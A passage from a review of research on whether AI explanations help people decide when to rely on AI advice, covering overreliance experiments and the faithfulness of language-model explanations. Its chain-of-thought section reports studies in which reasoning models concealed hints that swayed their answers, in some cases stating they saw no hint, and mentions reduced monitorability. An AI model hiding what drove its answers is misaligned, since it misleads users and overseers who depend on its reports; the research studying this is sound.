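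The case for trying to raise trust is strongest when a system works well but people ignore it. Woodcock and colleagues point out that a symptom checker can relieve a health service only if people follow its advice instead of asking a doctor for a second opinion. They also note that this is the health service's goal, while the patient wants to find out what is wrong with her. The two goals coincide when the advice is right, but when it is wrong, an explanation meant to make her comply works against her goal.

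A reliable system's record is better evidence of its reliability than an explanation of one decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides of whether trust requires explanation. Some writers ask how patients can entrust their lives to decisions when nobody can know how they were reached. Others reply that clinicians don't need an in-depth explanation of each recommendation if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate, and that patients trust what their doctors recommend. The first argument is persuasive when no good record exists, or when a patient differs from the people on whom the developers tested the system. But it supports only explanations that let people check a decision, not ones meant to reassure them.

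Atf and Lewis draw a related distinction between trust enforcement, in which someone tries to produce trust by presenting selected information, and trust empowerment, in which someone provides all the relevant information and lets people decide for themselves. They also advise designers to make systems trustworthy even if users do not trust them at once. But their meta-analysis counts both kinds of trust together, so a company that gained users' trust with flattering charts would raise the correlation as much as one that gave them all the facts. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review by Asan and colleagues for the view that clinicians' trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible.

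In Rudin and colleagues' view, recipients have to do more than report their trust on a scale. To tell whether they should trust a program, they have to notice what is wrong with its reasons. The analyst could do this because he knew how payments work. Most people who watched the symptom checker suggest temporal arteritis could not have judged whether a painful jaw was a good reason for the diagnosis. Even an accurate and complete explanation could give them no better grounds for trust or distrust than they had before.

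## Whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI

People's stated trust in a system only partly predicts whether they follow it. Sun found that people who said they relied more on an AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variance in behaviour. Those who reported more reliance also tended to use the AI's explanations more and the underlying evidence less. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that someone who uses an explanation is checking the advice.

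To measure reliance, researchers give people a series of decisions and control when the AI is wrong. Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and underreliance is the share of right ones that they reject. The user's accuracy alone can be misleading. Suppose an AI answers 15 of 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without explanations, a user follows 10 of the 15 right answers and 3 of the 5 wrong ones, so she gets 12 questions right. With explanations, she follows 12 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, and gets 13 right. Her score improves because she follows a usually correct AI more often, even though she is no better at telling good advice from bad.

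### A visible formula and an overpriced apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more easily if they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula much like the lender's. One version used only two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other used six more, such as the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the price it produced. On ordinary apartments both versions gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

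The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed its predictions best, so they understood it in the sense that they could answer "what if" questions about it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the price from the eight-feature model followed theirs (p = 0.5). Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied their model's price.

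The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers invented it because the formula would overprice it, adding $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. Participants who saw the formula could see the cause of the error, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of participants who didn't see it (p = 0.003). The result held in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, closer to what most Americans pay.

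In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they heard that there would be a model, and revised their estimates afterwards. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = change in the person's estimate / distance from her first estimate to the model's

If someone first guesses $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.1 million, the weight they gave the prediction is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Again, people gave about as much weight to the simple visible formula as to the complex hidden one. But this time, those who saw a formula corrected the apartment's inflated price as well as the others did.

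Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had overwhelmed people with numbers, and that they therefore overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms unless they had already looked at the apartment by itself. In a fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less. With the warning, the gap disappeared for one unusual apartment (p = 0.996) and was no longer significant for another (p = 0.101).

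This fits the suspicion well for the first apartment, but for the second, the gap may only have shrunk. The researchers did not measure what people looked at, and all the errors came from one flaw in one formula, so other kinds of mistake might be easier to see. Still, the formula was a completely faithful explanation, and people could use it to predict the model's output. They missed a fact about the apartment that the formula did not highlight.

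### Making people think first

If people overlook mistakes because they look at the advice too soon or too quickly, a designer could slow them down. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In one design, people had to click to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own decision first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image.

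The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, and its suggestions were right for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing a different ingredient. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for four replacements.

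The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove. The middle column combines two designs that showed the suggestion and explanation at once, one of which also reported the AI's confidence when it was low.

| | No AI | Shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

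The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003), but people who had no AI still did much better on the meals it got wrong. The forcing designs also didn't improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs. People using the forcing designs seem to have rejected some good advice as well as bad advice.

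The explanations' content gave people little help in finding the errors. The carbohydrate and flavour figures described replacements for an ingredient that should have been kept. The useful clue was that an ingredient was missing from the list of recognised ingredients, and people had to compare the list with the photograph to notice it. No group received suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations raised or lowered overreliance.

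Buçinca and colleagues then split the participants at the median for need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys mental effort. Among high scorers, the forcing designs cut overreliance from 77% to 57% (p = 0.004). Among low scorers, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that forcing mainly benefits people with a high need for cognition, and warn that it could widen the performance gap between the two groups.

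The evidence that people with a high need for cognition improved more than those with a low one is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share who correctly chose what to remove rose by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group, both significant increases. When people also had to choose the best replacement, the high group improved from 2% to 11%, and the low group only from 3% to 6%. Buçinca and colleagues tested each group separately and do not report whether the two improvements differ from each other. Oddly, when the suggestion appeared at once, the high group followed wrong advice more often than the low group. The low group instead made more mistakes of their own, perhaps because they knew less about food or tried less hard.

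The designs that reduced overreliance most were also the ones people liked and trusted least. People high in need for cognition rated their trust in the AI at 3.89 out of 5 when the suggestion appeared immediately and 3.56 with a forcing design. A company that chose between the designs using a satisfaction survey would therefore pick one with more overreliance.

### What a check is worth

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that following an AI blindly can be a choice. People weigh, not necessarily consciously, what they would gain by checking its advice against the effort it would take.

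Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, and a person using it earns $1 for each correct answer. If she always follows the AI, she earns an average of 80 cents per question. If she checks its answers and always ends up with the right one, she earns $1, which is 20 cents more. But if the effort of checking is as unpleasant to her as losing 30 cents, checking leaves her with the equivalent of 70 cents, and she does better to follow the AI without checking. If an explanation makes checking easier, so that the effort is only as unpleasant as losing 10 cents, checking leaves her with the equivalent of 90 cents and is the better choice.

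The content of the explanation can make checking easier, for example by pointing to the one fact that needs checking. It also limits how many of the AI's errors she can correct. If it lets her catch and correct only half of them, checking is worth at most 10 cents, and she gains nothing by paying 10 cents for it.

The recipient's abilities affect the same calculation. For a person who reads slowly or struggles to keep several figures in mind, checking the same explanation might cost 25 cents of effort. That would leave her with 75 cents, so she would do better to follow the AI, even though she could understand the explanation if she tried. Lack of knowledge can increase the effort too, because she may have to look up a term first. This may be one reason non-experts are more prone to overreliance, a finding from earlier research that *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites. Need for cognition also fits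 this account, because effort is less of a burden to someone who enjoys it.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. If a correct answer paid $5, a perfect check would be worth up to $1, so even the person who values the effort of checking at 30 cents should check. The cognitive window is also based on comparing the effort of using an explanation with the effort of managing without it, but here people can also accept the answer without any thought.

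### Four exits and a path through the wall

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people in all. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the screen also highlighted a path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

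The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. The researchers expected the highlighted path to help most in the largest mazes, where solving one alone takes much more effort than following a line by eye. To make the explanation harder to check, they replaced the path with written directions such as "left, up, right, up". To vary the benefit of a right answer, they paid a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze.

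| Comparison | Maze | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or no explanation | 10 × 10 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path or no explanation | 25 × 25 | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path or no explanation | 50 × 50 | Lower with the path |
| Highlighted path or written directions | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Lower with the path |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent | 50 × 50 | Lower with 50 cents |

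The path also helped people in the largest mazes in the bonus study, which had 114 participants, so that benefit is fairly well supported. The lack of a difference in the smallest mazes is less informative because the researchers kept only small mazes that everyone in a pre-test solved without help. That probably left very little overreliance for an explanation to reduce.

The written directions gave the same route as the highlighted path, and people who received them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who received no explanation. This comparison is the most direct evidence that an explanation with the right content can fail because of the effort needed to use it. But the researchers recruited the written-directions group separately, after the others, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

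In another version, the highlighted path turned blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who used this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Each saw about three wrong suggestions, so this result comes from only about 45 decisions, but it suggests that people rarely follow an AI when its mistake is obvious.

Overreliance in these studies means choosing the AI's wrong exit, so a person who rejects that exit and picks another wrong one still counts as a success. If she finds the mistake in the path and then guesses among the other three exits, she has a one in three chance of being right. In the example with the $1 reward, her check would then be worth only about 7 cents (a third of 20 cents). However, in an unplanned analysis, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people with the highlighted path also chose the right exit more often in the largest mazes.

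The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Seventy-six participants could either earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion or earn fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The computer adjusted the lower payment to find how much each person would give up. They gave up about 19 credits more for highlighted paths than for written directions, and about 17 more for highlighted paths in medium mazes than in easy ones. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents. But the preferences match the account, and the researchers measured them separately from overreliance.

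### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

Other experiments have found that explanations make people accept more wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, right or wrong. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that written explanations supporting the AI's answer cause the same problem, because people tend to believe plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic.

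Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute such results to the effort that explanations require. To answer a question about a text, a person has to read the text, and reading the AI's argument for its answer takes about as much work, so the explanation doesn't make the answer easier to check. They also suggest that one of Bansal's tasks, judging whether a review was positive or negative, was too easy for explanations to help.

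This could account for explanations that have no effect, but by itself it doesn't account for harm. People could ignore an explanation that isn't worth checking and accept as many wrong answers as before. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people accept more wrong answers because they treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention an experiment in which empty explanations raised trust in a recommender almost as much as real ones.

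An explanation can make checking cheaper and still make people less willing to check. Suppose an impressive explanation leads the person in the example to believe that the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, when it is still wrong 20% of the time. She now thinks a perfect check is worth 5 cents, so she won't make one even if the explanation has cut its cost to 10 cents. The maze researchers tried to prevent such effects by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", telling participants that they could reject them, and letting everyone see the AI make mistakes during training.

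The explanations also differed in whether a person could use them to check the AI's answer. If the highlighted path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit must be right. This would be true even if the AI had picked the exit at random and drawn the route afterwards, so the path can be useful without being faithful to how the AI found the exit. The apartment formula faithfully shows where the price came from, but checking the arithmetic won't show that the price is right. For that, a person has to judge what a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom apartment.

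Many real explanations are more like the formula. The lender's credit analyst can confirm that the program subtracted 10 points for a missed payment, but he can't judge from this whether the applicant will repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were unusually good, and that methods such as SHAP don't necessarily help people judge whether a prediction is true.

Like the cognitive window, their account is too easy to apply after the fact. When the path had no clear effect in medium mazes, they suggested that the mazes were not hard enough. Almost any disappointing result can be explained by saying that the task was too easy or the explanation too difficult. A stricter test would first measure how long people take to check each explanation and to do each task alone, then use those times to predict which explanations will reduce overreliance.

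Vasconcelos and colleagues also mention clinicians who had no time to study explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. Such evidence could help a doctor judge whether a prediction is worth checking.

### Used cars and the evidence in 2026

Pooled evidence gives little support to the idea that explanations generally improve decisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI predictions improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. It also cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. An average effect of zero is still consistent with some explanations helping, as the highlighted path did, and others doing harm.

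Their own experiment examined right and wrong advice separately. In it, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and a verdict on each price from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the verdict was correct for 75% of them. Half the participants also received written reasons for each verdict.

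| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The rise in the first row is significant (p = 0.007), but the fall in the second is not (p = 0.515). Accuracy improved by about 3 percentage points, most of which could have come from people following the AI more often, whether or not it was right. If they had accepted both right and wrong advice 4.7 points more often, their accuracy would have risen by 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 4.7, or about 2.4 points. Mishra and colleagues likewise warn against concluding that the reasons helped people tell good advice from bad. Each person received only about four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in how often people rejected them.

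Participants rejected the AI's verdict in 30.5% of all cases, and the AI was right in about two thirds of those. Even the most accurate of the four groups judged only 66.9% of the prices correctly, whereas following the AI every time would have given them 75%. As with the apartments, people lost more accuracy by rejecting correct verdicts than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

The experiment also showed half the participants separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, alongside the combined verdict. When the two separate verdicts agreed, people were more willing to accept the combined one. Disagreement had no detectable effect, although Mishra and colleagues had expected it to make people more cautious. Overall, people who saw the separate verdicts rejected wrong advice less often (35.8%, compared with 41.9% without them, p = 0.040).

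Participants had no good reason to be reassured when the AI's two verdicts agreed, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. But participants did not know this, and in everyday life agreement between two sources is often a good sign. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, telling people what a conflict implies about the AI's reliability, and explaining the conflict itself. If the photographs suggest a fair price and the technical details do not, the explanation could point a buyer to the high mileage, which the photographs can't show. She could then check one fact instead of weighing two arguments, but the researchers have not yet tested whether this would lead her to reject more of the AI's mistakes.

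## Written explanations from language models

GPT-5.1 explained its verdicts on used cars in finished prose, but Doran, Schulz and Besold proposed that a truly explainable system must also reach its explanation by reasoning. Whether a language model does this depends partly on when it writes its reasons.

If a model answers first and writes its reasons afterwards, the reasons can't have produced the answer, though they may correctly describe what did. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, and each word becomes part of the input for the words that follow. The written steps can therefore contribute to the answer, which is closer to the 2017 proposal. But the model computes every word from its whole input with a very large number of weights, and the text may leave out some of what influenced the answer. Unlike the network behind the Frogger rationales, which had no access to the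 agent's calculations, a language model describes its own output, so it might be able to report what led to it.

### Lessons in finding a fault

A model's written explanation can teach its reader something even if it doesn't accurately reflect the model's own reasoning. In 2025, Ai and colleagues tested this using the standard of ultra-strong machine learning, which requires people who study an explanation to do better than people who learn without it. They wanted to teach an efficient way to find a fault in an electrical circuit.

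Each circuit has batteries, a lightbulb and several gates, which pass on current only if they receive it from every incoming cable. Exactly one gate is faulty, so the bulb is off. A person tests the circuit by supplying power to one of the cables. If the bulb turns on, the fault lies before that cable, and otherwise it lies elsewhere. The best first test divides the suspect gates as evenly as possible, so that either result rules out about half of them.

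The researchers scored each choice by the information it would provide:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of suspect gates in the smaller group. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit, a two-and-six split gives 0.81, and a one-and-seven split gives 0.54. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the best available test in each problem scored 1. The scale is lenient, since a person who picks a two-and-six split when an even one is available still scores 0.81.

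Hopper, a system that learns logical rules from examples, learned the strategy as five short programs. Two language models trained on computer code, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B and StarCoder V2 15B, each described the programs in plain English. DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet then combined the descriptions into one explanation. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini scored the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. They generally rated them above what a reasoning model wrote from the programs alone. They also rated explanations produced this way above the hand-made ones from the Island Game and merge sort experiments. The researchers checked the top-scoring quarter themselves and chose one explanation for each of three lessons.

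The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who were very slow. Forty of the remaining 144 learned only from feedback on their answers. Another 62 also received the model-written explanations, and 42 received short explanations by an expert. Both of these groups also saw extra highlights on the diagrams. Everyone then chose the first test in 15 problems. Five were about circuits, five about clogs in water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list, and the same strategy works for all three kinds.

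The groups did not differ significantly in circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The self-learning and model-written text groups had 40 and 62 people, which was probably enough to detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations but possibly too few to detect a smaller one.

Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 people who had done best on their first problem. In circuits, those with the expert's text scored about one standard deviation higher than those with model-written text or none. Model-written text was no better than none (p = 0.75). The evidence for the expert's text is weak because the researchers had not planned the comparison and the three groups averaged fewer than 20 people. If the first problem came after the lessons, the explanations may also have affected who was among the 56.

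### Why the well-rated text failed to teach

The researchers' main explanation is that the model-written text took too much effort to read for what it offered, as the cognitive window would predict. In the third lesson, for example, the expert used 38 words to tell the reader to note the sizes of the two groups for each possible test and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version has about 320 words. It introduces four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and an "Optimal Test Finder", and the rule about the smaller group appears in brackets about two thirds of the way through.

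Length can't be the only reason, since the expert's short text did not help people overall either. The second lesson, which DeepSeek R1 wrote, also seems to contain a mistake. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which feeds the bulb, and a person supplies power to the cable from gate 1 to gate 3. If the bulb turns on, gate 1 is faulty, and if it stays dark, the fault is in gate 2 or 3. The expert's text gives this division because it groups the gates whose cables all lead to the test point. DeepSeek R1's text groups the gates that receive power only through the test point. No gate fits that description here, because gate 3 also depends on gate 2. A reader who followed the text would therefore conclude that the test does not divide the gates at all. The two texts agree only when the circuit has no branches. The researchers had chosen DeepSeek R1's text because they thought it described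 the strategy correctly.

The models that scored the explanations were also poor at finding mistakes. Another text, which the researchers rejected, contained a strategy that fails in many circuits, but DeepSeek R1 gave it 8 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 6 and o3-mini 9. The scoring criteria rewarded depth and detail, and the models didn't have to solve circuits from memory after scoring a lesson.

### Longer text and more confidence

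Extra words can also affect how much people believe an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers compared people's estimates with the internal probability each model assigned to its answer, which participants did not see.

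The table shows how well each estimate separated right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Model's internal probability | People who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 59% |

The models therefore held useful information about their own reliability that did not reach readers through the text.

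In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while bare answers included only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident in answers with long explanations. But they separated right from wrong answers no better with long explanations (54%) than with bare answers (57%).

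People were less confident in a model's answer when its wording expressed doubt. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of using such wording whenever the model's internal probability was low. They kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to fit the probability, and found that people's confidence in these answers followed the models' accuracy more closely. This is promising, but nobody used a system that worked this way, and people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

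Even when the doubt in an explanation is well matched, the reason given for it can be false. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When the researchers instructed it to sound unsure, it explained its doubt by saying that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

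### Equally good reasons for right and wrong answers

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, factual questions that each had two possible answers. They asked it to explain why the right answer was correct, and also why the wrong one was. Then 308 people in the US each answered eight questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional assistant whose responses the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

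| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Followed wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, while sources made them follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often. Half the answers were wrong, and people got 44.5% of the questions right with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both. Adding an explanation to the sources did not improve accuracy.

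When Theta gave no sources, people rated how well it justified its answers at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. They had little chance of judging the reasons from their own knowledge, because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. That choice also explains why people followed wrong answers more often than right ones when Theta gave only an answer. On easier questions, readers might notice more of the mistakes.

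Some explanations contradicted the answers they were meant to support. Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions of this kind. People still followed those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations (p = 0.002). The contradictions came from only three questions and the researchers did not assign them at random, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference.

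Sources give a reader something to check the answer against, but 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't. The people who clicked may already have been more careful.

Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean reasons why an answer is correct. They don't claim that these reasons produced the answer, and in their experiment the reasons couldn't have, because the researchers had supplied it.

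### Influences that a chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so there is more reason to expect it to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards. Researchers have tested this with a form of erasure test, comparing a model's answers with and without a hint planted in the question. Suppose a language model approves a loan application, but refuses the same application when the file includes a manager's remark that he would turn it down. If the model's reasoning then mentions only the applicant's income, it has left out the remark that changed the decision.

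Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran a well-known early test of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example before the question was option A, and in another, the user suggested an answer. These cues led the models to wrong answers, reducing accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The cues hardly ever appeared in the models' explanations, which gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

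Those models wrote step-by-step reasoning because the prompt asked for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the data attached to the question. When the hint led the model to switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged using the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

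*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which some reasoning models used a hint in the question to answer it but wrote that they saw no hint, rather than just leaving it out of their explanations.

What a reader learns also depends on which text she sees. Many reasoning models produce a long stretch of thinking and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking. It acknowledged the hint in both texts in about 32% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have learned of the hint in about a third of cases, and someone who also read the thinking in almost nine tenths. These rates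 are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, since the models differed and the researchers may have counted acknowledgements differently. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed reduced monitorability, meaning that people can learn less about what it is doing by observing it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) maintains that a chain of thought can be faithful even when it doesn't mention the hint. One argument for this is that every explanation leaves things out. A model might work through a question properly, find two options nearly equal and use the hint to choose between them. Its reasoning would then be true but incomplete. That may be enough for a student who wants to understand the subject, but it doesn't help a credit analyst who needs to know that a manager's remark decided the case.

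Hints also test only one kind of influence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models are less easily swayed by hints, so these tests yield fewer and fewer cases. The tests can't show how faithful a model's reasons are when nobody has planted a hint.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that works on ordinary questions. A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with similar inputs, which is much like Páez's standard of being able to answer "what if" questions. They measure this by how much of the possible improvement in prediction the explanation brings about:

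normalized gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose a predictor sees that a model refused an applicant with an income of $45,000 and one missed payment, and has to guess the model's decisions about similar applicants. If the predictor gets 70% right without the model's explanation and 79% with it, the explanation raised accuracy by 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30% of the possible gain.

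The researchers tested 18 models, from small ones such as Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no judgements about matters such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would leave, and chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The predictors then guessed the model's answer for another case from the same data, which differed from the first case in at most two features. The explanations helped the predictors for all 18 models, with gains from 11% to 37%. Across tasks, the gain was highest for diabetes (43%) and lowest for the self-driving car (6%).

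This is the most favourable evidence about self-written explanations so far, but it does not prove they are faithful, because any sensible reason for a decision might help a predictor guess the next decision. To test this possibility, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation |
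|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better in every family, and the difference is statistically reliable. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. But the outsider's explanation achieved about nine tenths of the gain without access to the model's workings, so most of the benefit comes from having a plausible account of the decision, whoever wrote it. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that an explanation can be useful without being faithful applies here too.

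Explanations also misled the predictors. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have expected it to go straight again.

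In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations help people predict its answers. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The published results cover 100 questions of each of seven kinds, so the rise in accuracy amounts to about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance.

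Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their human results support only a weaker claim. Language models in the same study improved far more than people did, by about 15 percentage points on average for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. They matched the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time, in a task with two possible answers. Language models' gains are therefore a poor guide to how much explanations will help people.

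The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it gave a rule they could apply directly to the new question. Some volunteers switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a detail that sounded relevant. One participant read GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and took it as a sign that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic.

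*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) reported less favourable results, even with language models as predictors. It looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, instead of yes-or-no judgements about rows of data. Explanations by Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After the two models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were often wrong.

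The task may explain why this result differs from Mayne and colleagues'. A patient's record lists only a few features, so an explanation that names the important ones considerably narrows down the model's next answer. An open-ended prompt can influence a model in many more ways, so an explanation may name a plausible influence and miss the one that mattered.

### Fitting the words to the reader

Unlike a fixed set of explanation pages, a language model can rewrite its reasons for a particular person. It could define a term for a novice, shorten a paragraph for a slow reader, or address the comparison the applicant has in mind. This would meet much of Besold and Uckelman's demand for explanations that depend on the recipient.

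There is still little evidence that such rewriting helps people. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In a second round, participants could ask it to explain step by step, explain as if to a five-year-old, or give its sources. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and changed from a wrong answer to a right one in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so the extra conversation raised confidence more often than it corrected an answer.

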